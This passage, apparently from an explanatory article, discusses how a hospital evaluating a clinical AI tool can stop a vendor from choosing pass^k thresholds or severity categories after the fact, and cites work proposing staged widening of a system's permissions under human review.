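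If the vendor can choose k after seeing the results, it can report very different reliability figures from the same 2,000 runs. The tool's pass^2 is 87%, its pass^5 is 81% and its pass^10 is 75%, so it would meet an 80% standard at k = 5 and miss it at k = 10. Severity thresholds are just as easy to change. Reclassifying the three severe failures as moderate would get the tool approved, so the hospital should write down what counts as severe before the first run.

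Rabanser and colleagues also worry that organisations will treat a passed test as sufficient and release systems too early. The hospital's test covers adults on two wards, so a pass would be weak evidence about children. It also wouldn't show whether staff will keep checking the lists carefully after six months without a serious mistake. In *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) suggest widening a clinical system's permissions in stages. At first the system only flags problems, and later it makes recommendations that people review. It acts directly only after strong evidence of safe behaviour, and then only in narrow, supervised uses. A hospital that did this could collect the thousands of cases it needs while staff still checked each one.
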